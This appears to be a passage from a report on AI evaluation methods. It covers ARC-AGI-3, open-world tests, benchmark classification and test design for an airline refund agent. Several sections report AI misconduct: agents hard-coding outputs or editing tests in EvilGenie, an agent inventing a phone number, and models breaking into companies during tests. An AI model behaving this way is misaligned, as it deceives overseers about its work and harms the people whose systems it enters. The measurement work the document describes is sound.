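ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, takes this further by giving no instructions. The system has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action per turn, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Each game has several levels, and later levels require the system to combine what it learned in earlier ones. The games are deterministic, so two systems' paths through a game differ only if the systems choose different actions.

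#### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, scores efficiency as well as success. If a strong human player needs h actions for a level and the system needs a, the system's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a cap to limit the credit for beating the human. A system that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, and unfinished levels score zero.

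Suppose system A completes all five levels with twice the human's actions, so it gets 25% for each level and 25% for the game. System B matches the human on levels 1 and 2, needs twice the actions on level 3 and never finishes level 4. It gets zero for level 4 and for level 5, which it never reaches, so its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, which is also 25%. The same score can therefore describe a system that slowly learns the whole game or one that starts quickly and then gets stuck.

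For the human comparison, ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two completed it. The claim that "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore means that some people solved each one, though up to eight in ten may have failed. The baseline for each level comes only from people who finished that level, so it leaves out those who gave up.

#### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

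When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI then published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). One setting kept the model's reasoning between turns, and the other, compaction, condensed long histories so that the model could continue working from them. With both, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%. That is almost five times 7.8%, so the "tripled" in the title probably refers to a different comparison. The Decoder quotes François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, as calling the use of different settings "a potential parity issue" but an acceptable one if developers report the settings and the cost.

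ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter adds the developer's own methods for preserving earlier reasoning. The highest scores in ARC Prize's *Results* and the standard scores that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* put the leading models in different orders:

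| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Part of the standard score reflects how well a model takes notes. In ARC Prize's September test of GPT-6 Astra, the standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort, but every setting scored at least 96.7% with the provider adapter. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The standard score is suited to comparing models, but the adapter score better indicates the performance a customer will get.

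A harness can also make a model look more generally skilled than it is. Before the launch, the foundation asked researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on other games. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, up from 0% without it, but still scored 0% on another game. The foundation therefore keeps harnesses built for its games off the official leaderboard and scores models on private games that differ in kind from the public ones.

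With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to stay more efficient than AI for longer. The result is strong evidence that the best models can quickly learn the rules of small, unfamiliar games. It is weaker evidence about work where the goal is unclear or other people keep changing the situation. The test still has some use because many models remain far from the ceiling. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 2.55%.

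### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers have gone beyond games and simulations and given AI agents long tasks in the real world. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose five features for recognising such tests:

- the agent deals with live users, services or platforms;
- the task would take a person days or weeks;
- there are only one or a few tasks;
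- people may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the skill being tested;
- the testers mainly study the record of what the agent did, instead of calculating a score.

A test needn't have all five. Kapoor and colleagues include an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler inside a closed environment, because it was a single long task that people studied closely. The experiment cost about $20,000, which helps explain why such tests are rarely repeated.

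#### Publishing an app

For their own first test, the researchers asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, which included certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

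People stepped in five times. Apple's rules or a software crash caused four of these interventions, and the agent caused the fifth by losing track of login details it already had. The test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Most of the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, found a cheaper way to check, which cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3.

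Publication can be checked, so the test had something like a reference answer. It was a crude one, since Apple approved an app whose sound switch does nothing. The record of the run showed behaviour that a pass-or-fail score would have hidden. The agent made up a phone number when filling in a form, although it had asked for help with the login details.

The researchers had told the agent that they were testing it and would count avoidable requests for help. As they argue, this doesn't weaken the main result, since a success shows ability either way. But the instruction may have encouraged the agent to invent the phone number, so the run is much better evidence of what the agent can do than of what it tends to do.

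#### What one success is worth

Kapoor and colleagues argue that testers need large samples to estimate average performance but not to show what is possible. A single success is enough reason to warn Apple that automated submissions may be coming, and the researchers told the company about their results four weeks before publishing them. But one success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability, because at 95% confidence it is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Human help also makes the result harder to interpret, because someone has to judge which obstacles were incidental. The researchers acknowledge that classing the crash as incidental was a judgement call.

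They also say that these tests can't rank models. Two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents, and the setting also changes. A new model attempting the same task next year may find a description of this year's solution online or meet a stricter reviewer.

### Comparing systems that faced different tests

On a fixed test, the airline can look at the 20 requests on which two assistants differed and see what went wrong. After an adaptive test, the assistants may have few requests in common, and after a simulated conversation, they may share only the opening message. The airline then can't be sure that a difference in scores comes from the assistants, because one may have had a harder test.

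An adaptive test puts all systems on one scale, but the comparison is only as good as the estimates of question difficulty. Also giving every system the same ten requests would provide a direct, though imprecise, check. In a search for failures, the testers can keep the scenarios, auditor, judge and budget the same for every system, even though the conversations will diverge.

Interactive tests need repeated runs, because luck early in a run can affect everything that follows. Suppose an airline is choosing between two assistants. In three runs each, A completes 60%, 70% and 80% of the work in a simulated day, and B completes 55%, 65% and 75%. A's average is 5 points higher, but each assistant's results vary by 20 points, so the airline shouldn't choose A on this evidence. With only one run of each, it could have seen anything from a 25-point lead for A to a 15-point lead for B.

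## Five evaluations classified, and how far classifiers agree

Of the five evaluations below, MMLU is easy to classify on all three questions. For each of the other four, the answer to at least one question is doubtful.

### MMLU

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU in 2020. It has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law, and each question has four options.

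MMLU measures capability, because a system that misses a question on contract law would need to know more law to get it right, and a different incentive wouldn't help. Even the questions about morally dubious acts measure capability, since they test whether a system recognises the conventional judgement rather than how it behaves. The listed answers are reference answers, and the questions are fixed.

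If one system scores 90% and another 60%, the first is much better at picking the right answers to exam questions. The scores don't show that the first system would give a client good legal advice, because clients give disorganised accounts of their problems and don't supply a list of possible answers. Differences of one or two percentage points between top scores mean little because about 6.5% of the reference answers are wrong.

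Even with a test this simple, published scores may not be comparable. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected results for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. For Llama 3.2, Hugging Face had reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models under the same name.

### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced in 2021, has 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The right answer is nothing in particular, but many people would say arthritis.

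"Capability" is the best label for TruthfulQA, although its name suggests a test of honesty, which would be a behaviour test. A chatbot that says cracking your knuckles causes arthritis has most likely absorbed the myth, and better knowledge would correct it. The question gives the system no reason to mislead anyone, whereas the honesty benchmark MASK deliberately applies pressure to mislead. TruthfulQA scores also rise closely with general capability.

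That label fits today's assistants better than the models of 2021. Larger models then tended to score lower, apparently because they imitated the myths in their training text better, and GPT-3's score depended heavily on the prompt. A model that repeats what web pages usually say when it could give the right answer is showing a tendency, so someone classifying the test in 2021 could reasonably have chosen "mixed".

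TruthfulQA's questions are fixed. In the multiple-choice version, a program checks answers against a key. In the open-ended version, a judge compares each reply with lists of true and false answers, so this version is also scored with reference answers. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a system could get full marks for truthfulness by declining every question. The test therefore separately scores how informative the answers are.

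A system that does well on both scores rarely repeats these misconceptions, but it might still lie to a passenger about a fare when the lie would earn the airline more.

### SWE-bench Verified

Each of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified pairs a bug report from an open-source Python project with the project's code from before the fix. An agent searches, edits and runs the code, and then a program runs tests that the agent could not see.

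The benchmark measures capability, because a model that fails a repair usually needs better programming skills. The test results serve as a reference answer because they are a checkable end state. The items are fixed, but the work on each one is interactive, because the environment responds to every command.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and leakage into training data, and recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Less than five months later, after an audit, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. If all of those tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would score about 70%. If some of them accept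 wrong solutions, scores could also be too high.

One kind of flaw is a test that requires something the task never mentions, such as the exact name of a constant. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) found that 25 of 98 graded tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone, required unstated names or file paths that an agent could not have inferred. Units of code with this problem failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without it. Removing the affected tests barely changed the ranking of agents. In four other benchmarks, the flaw was common where the task descriptions were release notes or model-written summaries, and rare where the makers had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

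*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail. It would list audit results, hidden requirements and checks for leaks, and give a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

SWE-bench Verified can still support a coarse claim, such as that an agent that repaired 70% of the bugs is better at this kind of work than one that repaired 20%. But a three-point gap between two current models is no basis for choosing one over the other, because changing the harness alone can move a score by more than that.

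### FutureEval

*FutureEval* (2026) is a forecasting benchmark from Metaculus, an online prediction platform. Metaculus runs major models with a single fixed prompt and ranks them. It also holds tournaments in which developers enter their own bots for prize money. Professional forecasters answer some of the tournament questions for comparison.

The tournaments measure capability, because better forecasts take more skill and the prizes encourage developers to make their bots perform as well as possible. The test is refreshed, with new questions each season. Contamination is hardly possible, since nobody knows the answers yet.

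An outcome can be a reference answer even though nobody knows it when the bot makes its forecast, because it doesn't depend on the forecast. The testers have to wait for the outcome, though, and they need many of them, because a forecast that gives an event a 70% chance may still be good if the event doesn't happen.

For an event that happens, Metaculus compares the two teams with the formula

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

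If the professionals gave the event 70% and the bots 57%, the bots score about −21. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average scores of the bot team, which for the latest season combined the ten best bots:

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
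| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is about the size of the difference between forecasts of 70% and 69.8% for an event that happens. It is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). This p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points, so either team could have a modest lead.

In the spring season, which Wilson analysed in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), the professionals had three days for each question, while the bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of that period and may have had fresher news. Easier questions can also narrow the gap between the two teams, because both then give similar forecasts, but this is unlikely to explain most of the change since 2025.

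The results support the claim that a team of the best bots now forecasts almost or about as well as professionals on questions like these, but not that bots in general do. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, and four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot.

### EvilGenie

Some agents have cheated on SWE-bench by looking at later versions of the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measures how often agents cheat. It puts each of 154 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench in a folder with the test program and most of the test cases. An agent can cheat by editing the tests or by "hard-coding", which means writing the expected outputs into its code or reading them from the test cases.

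Nine of the problems were ambiguous. Their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, so an honest solution could fail. A third category, heuristic solutions, consists of code that passes many test cases but doesn't solve the problem in general.

| Agent | Hard-coded, 145 clear problems | Hard-coded, 9 ambiguous problems | Heuristic, 145 clear problems |
|---|---|---|---|
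| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% | 20.7% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22.2% | 0% |

EvilGenie measures behaviour, because an agent that can't solve a problem can still submit an honest failure. Capability still affects how often agents cheat. When the researchers compared more models with one standard scaffold, those that solved more problems generally cheated less. The researchers could not rule out that better models cheat just as readily on problems that are hard enough for them. The items are fixed, and the work is interactive because the agent can run the tests and see the results.

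The scoring is harder to classify. A program can detect an edited test file, but deciding whether code is a general solution takes judgement. The researchers used AI judges, had people review the flagged cases, and withheld some test cases as a check. That check was imperfect. Of the 14 solutions that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, 4 were honest attempts, and 3 of Claude's heuristic solutions passed every test. The main score therefore rests on judgement, not on a reference answer. It also depends heavily on which behaviours count. GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs when only outright cheating counted, and 25.3% when heuristic solutions counted too.

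The results support the claim that these agents hard-code answers far more often when the tests are likely to reject honest work. Codex did so on 4 of the 9 ambiguous problems and 1 of the 145 clear ones. The results don't support the claim that Codex cheats in 0.7% of real programming work, because one case in 145 is compatible with any rate up to about 4%, and real work offers different opportunities to cheat. In *SpecBench* (2026), which uses programs of up to 110,000 lines, cheating shows up as flaws in a program's architecture instead of tampering with tests.

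### The main evaluations in one table

The table also includes the other main evaluations from earlier sections. If an evaluation has several scores, the labels describe the main one unless the row lists more.

| Evaluation | Measures | Scored against | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Capability | Reference answers | Fixed |
| GPQA-Diamond | Capability | Reference answers | Fixed |
| GSM8K | Capability | Reference answers | Fixed |
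| WMDP | Capability (dangerous knowledge) | Reference answers | Fixed |
| TruthfulQA | Mainly capability | Reference answers | Fixed |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Capability | Reference answers | Fixed, mostly private |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Capability | A program that checks proofs | Fixed |
| LiveBench | Capability | Reference answers | Refreshed |
| LiveCodeBench | Capability | Programs that check results | Refreshed |
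| FutureEval | Capability | Outcomes known later | Refreshed |
| DyVal | Capability | Reference answers | Generated |
| Dynabench | Capability | Answers that people agree on | Adaptive |
| SWE-bench Verified | Capability | Programs that check results | Fixed items, interactive |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Capability | Programs that check results | Fixed items, interactive |
| METR's time horizon | Capability | Programs that check results | Fixed items, interactive |
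| ARC-AGI-3 | Capability | Levels completed, with human action counts as a yardstick | Fixed games, interactive |
| App Store test | Capability | Apple's approval and a study of the record | One task, interactive |
| GDPval | Capability | Experts' preferences | Fixed |
| AGC-Bench | Capability, if the prompt asks for creativity | Judges for many of its datasets | Fixed |
| MT-Bench | Mixed | A judge | Fixed |
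| HealthBench | Mixed | Rubrics | Fixed |
| LMArena | Mixed | Visitors' preferences | Visitors keep adding prompts |
| MASK | Behaviour (honesty) and capability (accuracy) | The model's own neutral answers; known facts | Fixed |
| EvilGenie | Behaviour | Judges and human review | Fixed items, interactive |
| Petri | Behaviour | A judge | Interactive |
| Bloom | Behaviour | A judge | Generated and interactive |

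### How often raters agree

Another careful reader might fill in some rows differently. In *A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments*, Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) measured how often people agree on such labels. They defined 18 facets of an evaluation and wrote a rubric for choosing a value for each. Four co-authors, all students in AI-related subjects, applied the rubric to 23 "evaluation instruments" (benchmarks, datasets and competitions), ranging from the image-recognition contest ImageNet to a football league for robots.

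All four students rated the first 13 instruments, in batches of 2 and 11. Two students rated each of the last 10, to save effort. Three of the facets come close to the three questions:

| Facet | Possible values | All four agreed (of 13) | Both agreed (of 10) | Total (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Task performance or a capability | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Whether its items vary | Fixed, altered or newly created | 6 | 9 | 15 |
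| How it is scored | Manually, automatically or both | 12 | 10 | 22 |

The two students agreed slightly less often than chance on whether an instrument measures capability or behaviour. The two values were about equally common, so raters tossing coins would agree on about 5 instruments out of 10, and the students agreed on 4. The group of four did better than chance, since four people tossing coins would have been unanimous on fewer than 2 of the 13.

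Chance could explain much of the near-perfect agreement on scoring, because nearly all the instruments had automatic scoring. Two raters who each wrote "automatic" at random 90% of the time would agree on about 82% of instruments. With a sample of 23, the difference between 9 and 22 is too large to be luck, but the difference between 9 and 15 might be.

The students also had help that an ordinary reader would lack. Between batches, the researchers clarified some descriptions and changed a few of the available values, and the students then revised their earlier ratings. At the end, the students discussed their ratings and made further changes, though nobody asked them to reach a consensus. The figures therefore measure agreement under a rubric adjusted to these instruments, and newcomers rating an unfamiliar test would probably agree less.

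Raters disagreed partly because the instruments' documentation was often thin or described the same test as a task in one place and a capability in another. The distinction itself also caused disagreement, since recognising objects, for example, is both a specific task and a visual capability. A later OECD chapter by Cohn and Hernández-Orallo extended the sample to 36 instruments, and this facet was again among those with the least agreement. They point out that a score on a test of task performance doesn't by itself support a conclusion about capability, so the label affects how people use the score.

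These facets don't match the three questions exactly. "Task performance" and "capability" would both count as capability in the table above, and none of the 18 facets covers behaviour. "Automatic" scoring includes scoring by an AI judge with a rubric as well as scoring against an answer key. The study is good evidence that people can disagree about what a test measures even with written definitions, but it doesn't show how often they would disagree about whether a test measures capability or behaviour.

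### Labels by subject

Reuel and colleagues labelled many more benchmarks, 635, but by subject. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each benchmark one or more of 18 tags, such as "mathematics", "law", "safety" and "agentic", based only on its name. Human reviewers then looked through the tags and changed them for 17 benchmarks. For example, the model had tagged JudgeBench as law, although the benchmark tests how well AI models work as judges. The reviewers left four doubtful cases unchanged. They changed fewer than 3% of the entries, but this doesn't show that the rest are right, because they started from the model's tags instead of labelling the benchmarks independently.

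The tags are meant for filtering a large collection and are good enough for that, but they can't be used to answer any of the three questions. The reviewers added "safety" to the tags of CyBench, a set of hacking tasks on which a higher score means a more dangerous ability. The same tag covers tests of whether a model avoids causing harm, where a higher score is better, so an average across "safety" benchmarks would be meaningless.

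Published results often lack the information needed to classify an evaluation by more than its subject. In the same collection, 96.5% of results were missing at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. No agentic benchmark result included the test plan or the limits on the run. Without such details, a reader can't tell whether a score reflects the best a system can do or an ordinary attempt.

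### Classifying the use of a score

The same items can serve different purposes. LiveCodeBench measures capability by counting how many problems a model solves. EvilGenie uses problems from LiveCodeBench to measure behaviour, by counting how often the model cheats on them. Metaculus' fixed prompt suits comparing models, while its tournaments come closer to showing the best that bots can do.

It is therefore worth classifying the use made of a score as well as the test, and recording the reason for each label. Suppose the airline is considering whether to let Codex change its booking software without review, and someone cites the 0.7% from EvilGenie. The record might look like this:

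| Entry | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Behaviour | The agent could have submitted an honest failure |
| Scoring | Judgement | People and AI judges decided which solutions were cheating |
| Kind of test | Fixed items, interactive | The same problems for every agent, which can run the tests |
| Airline's use of the score | Predicting behaviour at work | The airline wants to know how often Codex would cheat on its own code |
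| Fit between test and use | Weak | Short contest problems, GPT-5 instead of a current model, and only one case in 145 |

A colleague who disagrees can then challenge a particular reason. For instance, if the airline's own tasks resemble contest problems, the fit is better than recorded. Two people should fill in the labels separately before comparing them, since the students' results suggest that one person's label for what a test measures is not very reliable. If they still disagree after talking it over, the record should keep both labels and both reasons.

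## Choosing evaluations for a deployment decision

In the record for Codex, a published score was checked against the airline's purpose. When the airline can choose its own tests, it does better to start with the decision it has to make, because many tests could not change that decision, whether the score was high or low.

### From the decision to the test

The airline now wants its assistant to issue refunds. It can work out which tests it needs in five steps:

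1. State the decision and the alternative. Either the agent pays refunds of up to $300 by itself, or staff go on approving each one.
2. Write down the claim that would justify the decision, with a number. For example, the agent pays an undue refund in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.
3. Identify the property behind the claim. Working out what the airline owes a customer is mostly a capability, while holding firm when a customer presses for more is behaviour.
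4. Choose the scoring. The customer's account shows what the agent paid, so a program can check it. Whether the agent explained a refusal clearly is a matter for a judge.
5. Choose the design. Fixed items suit a comparison of two versions of the agent, and recent items suit a prediction about next month.

The team needs to set the number in step 2 before it sees the results. If it sees a rate of 1 in 400 first, it may talk itself into accepting that rate.

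Official guidance follows a similar order. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft is for technical staff at organisations that deploy, develop or test AI. Its three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It covers only automated benchmarks. NIST thinks these are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but can't meet every objective. Comments closed in March, and there was probably still no final version in July, because a guide published that month by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cited the draft.

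The Network's guide is more specific about choosing among existing tests. It recommends a survey of public benchmarks, followed by a written note on what each one claims to measure and how well its construction supports the claim. Evaluators should read some of the items themselves where they can. They should also record how the benchmark relates to their objective, and the guide allows for three relations:

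| Relation | The airline's version | What the airline has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Measures the property directly | Refund requests under its own fare rules | Whether the items cover the kinds of request it gets |
| Measures something related | A public test of customer-service agents in another business | Whether there is a good argument that the skills carry over |
| Predicts an outcome | A test whose scores have tracked complaints in the past | Whether the past data are good enough |

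Most public benchmarks will be in the second row for most buyers. The guide also lists practical matters, such as cost and whether others have published results on the same benchmark. Published results help even a team that distrusts them, because failing to reproduce a known score is often the first sign of a fault in the set-up.

A deployment usually depends on several things, but a benchmark measures only one at a time. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a second draft, NIST AI 200-2, in August. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The framework describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks", and the Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the airline, an Event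 could be a round of simulated conversations, and the Blocks could include correct payment and resistance to pressure.

A writer in Corporate Compliance Insights welcomes the draft's insistence on settling objectives first, having seen organisations become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. The airline could make the same mistake if it ran 20 respectable benchmarks and none of them involved refunds.

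### What buyers, developers and regulators need

The same agent can face three different decisions, and a test that is right for one may be useless for another.

| | Buyer | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to use the system for a particular job | Whether to release a version, and what to fix | Whether the risk to the public is acceptable |
| Claim needed | How well it will do here | Whether it is better than the last version, and where it fails | What it could do at worst, in anyone's hands |
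| Elicitation | The prompts and tools that staff will use | Ordinary for comparisons, strongest for dangerous capabilities | The strongest that a determined misuser could manage |
| Most useful tests | Its own recent requests | Large fixed sets and searches for failures | Tests of dangerous capabilities and of behaviour under pressure, repeated by outsiders |
| Main weakness | Few items and little access to the model | A commercial interest in good results | Dependence on what the developer discloses |

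Buyers rarely have the staff for this work, but some now get help. NIST's AI centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support evaluation at the point of purchase. NIST's programme of tests on unpublished data will also produce scores that buyers can use. However, PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warns against drawing broad conclusions from the early results because they cover few datasets and tasks.

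A regulator often needs to know what people can do with a system, which takes a human uplift study rather than a test of the system alone. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft on such studies for comment until 22 February. ("SI" is the US government's current term for AI.)

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The most detailed statement of what a regulator wants from evaluations is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It applies only to companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models and have signed it. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under the duties it covers. Those duties do not apply to an airline that builds an agent on someone else's model. Signing helps a company demonstrate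 compliance with the AI Act but is not conclusive evidence of it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers were to start on 2 August 2026.

Signatories must evaluate a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. Affordances include the tools, computing power and degree of autonomy that people give the model. The full text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities as possible sources of risk. Deception is in both lists, as an ability and as a tendency to use that ability harmfully.

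Not every entry in the Code matches the definitions used here. The Code classifies "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, so an agent that miscalculates one refund in ten would have a bad propensity by its terms, even though no incentive is involved and better arithmetic would fix the errors.

Capabilities matter more than propensities when a company decides whether to release a model. For most risks, signatories must define measurable tiers by capability and may also include propensities. This is sensible for misuse, where the bad intention comes from a person. It is less suited to harm like the break-ins of 2026, when Anthropic's models broke into real companies during tests, because the models' conduct mattered as much as their skill. Whatever the tiers, the company must leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation.

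The Code also sets a standard of rigour with three parts:

- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test. Evidence for it includes large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and measures to keep test items out of the training data.
- External validity means that the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company might show this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one.
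- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The Code's glossary doesn't include construct validity. A company could run a precise and repeatable test of textbook biology, and external validity would be the only heading under which to ask whether textbook biology is the skill a weapon-maker lacks.

The definition of elicitation covers propensities as well as capabilities. Signatories must bring out the full range of both that people could probably attain. That is the right instruction for a regulator who asks whether a model could ever behave in a certain way. But a company that reported the resulting figure as the rate in ordinary use would make its model look worse than it is.

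For each model, the company must report how it ran and scored the evaluations, how it elicited the model's capabilities and, where possible, how people did on the same tasks. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Most published results lack these details. The company sends them to the EU's AI Office, but the public gets at most a summary, so a buyer who wants them will have to ask the supplier.

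### Four tests for a refund agent

The refund decision depends on two claims, one about skill and one about conduct, and the airline also needs to know whether either stops being true later. That calls for four tests (the sizes are only illustrations):

| Test | Measures | Scored against | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 requests, half of them from customers with a right to a refund | Capability | Final state of the account | Fixed, five runs each |
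| 3,000 conversations with simulated customers who press for undue refunds | Behaviour | Final state of the account | Generated and interactive |
| 200 requests, rerun after every change to the agent | Both, for changes only | Final state of the account | Fixed |
| 200 real requests from last month | Performance in use | Decisions by experienced staff | Refreshed |

In the capability test, customers state their case plainly and accept the answer, so that failures mostly come from a lack of skill. The program should check that the agent paid the right amount to the right card, paid it once, and changed nothing else. The amount deserves particular attention because Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violation across all the models tested on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents.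 The researchers found this by checking the transcripts against a list of rules, and the overall accuracy scores would not have revealed it.

Half of the customers in this test are not owed a refund, so that an agent that pays everyone can't get full marks. The airline should report the results for the two halves separately. Refusing a refund it owes and paying one it doesn't owe are different mistakes with different consequences, and a change that reduces one often increases the other. The Network makes the same point about hiring software, where one company may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about filtering out weak ones.

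In the behaviour test, the simulated customers plead, threaten to go to the newspapers or claim that a colleague has already agreed. Each script has a control in which a customer with the same ticket asks once, politely. If the agent also pays in the control, it has probably misread the fare rules, and the failure should be counted in the capability results. The scripts should read like real messages, since an agent that recognises a test may behave differently. Some customers should have a valid claim and press hard for it, to catch an agent that has learned to refuse anyone who sounds angry.

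The fixed set shows whether an update broke something. If 12 requests that used to succeed now fail and 2 that used to fail now succeed, the score has dropped by 5 points. If the update were harmless, those 14 changes would split this unevenly only about 1% of the time. Staff can also read the 12 failed conversations, which are usually more useful to them than the score. Engineers will fix exactly these failures, so the set gradually becomes a poor guide to how good the agent is, and the airline also needs the refreshed sample. If the agent agrees with staff on 95% of 200 recent requests, the margin of error is about 3 points.

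#### Reliability over repeated runs

An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs sounds dependable. If the runs are independent, its pass^8, the chance of eight successes in a row, is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

To have a 90% chance of getting through eight runs without a mistake, the agent would need to succeed on about 98.7% of them.

The 43% figure holds for eight different customers taken at random, however the failures are spread over the requests. The spread matters when the same request is run eight times, as it did for pass^3. If four-fifths of requests always succeed and the rest succeed half the time, the average is still 90%, but about 80% of requests will pass all eight runs. The airline could then identify the difficult fifth and send it to staff, which would not be possible if any request might fail at any time.

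This is the reason for running each of the 400 requests five times. The Princeton researchers also used five runs per task when they evaluated 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They measured reliability in four ways:

- consistency between identical runs;
- robustness to changes in wording, data formats and infrastructure;
- predictability, or whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail;
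- safety, which includes how serious the failures are.

Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined score for the first three improved only slightly. The agents often coped with real technical faults, such as a service that stopped responding, but failed when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the results cover few benchmarks and none of this year's models. They are still a good reason to add reworded requests to the capability test.

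The reliability the airline needs depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. The researchers suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough if someone does, but not if the agent acts alone. On that view, a score that justifies letting the agent draft refunds for approval doesn't justify letting it issue them without approval.

#### Rare failures

A test in which nothing goes wrong doesn't show that nothing will. If the agent pays undue refunds at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

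(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

No undue refunds in 3,000 conversations therefore puts the rate below about 0.1%, just enough to support the claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000. A single undue refund would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%, and the airline would have to run more conversations or give up the claim. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 conversations with no undue refunds.

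The trials also have to differ enough from one another. If the airline runs 30 scripts 100 times each, the sample size is 30, the number of scripts, and a result of no failures is still consistent with failures in up to about 10% of situations.

The next step is to express the limits in dollars. Suppose the airline has 100,000 refund conversations a year, 5,000 of them with customers who press for undue refunds. An undue refund costs $150 on average, and staff approval costs $3 per conversation, or $300,000 a year.

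| Conversations | Clean trials so far | Highest plausible rate | Undue refunds a year, at most | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 with pressure | 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 | $750 |
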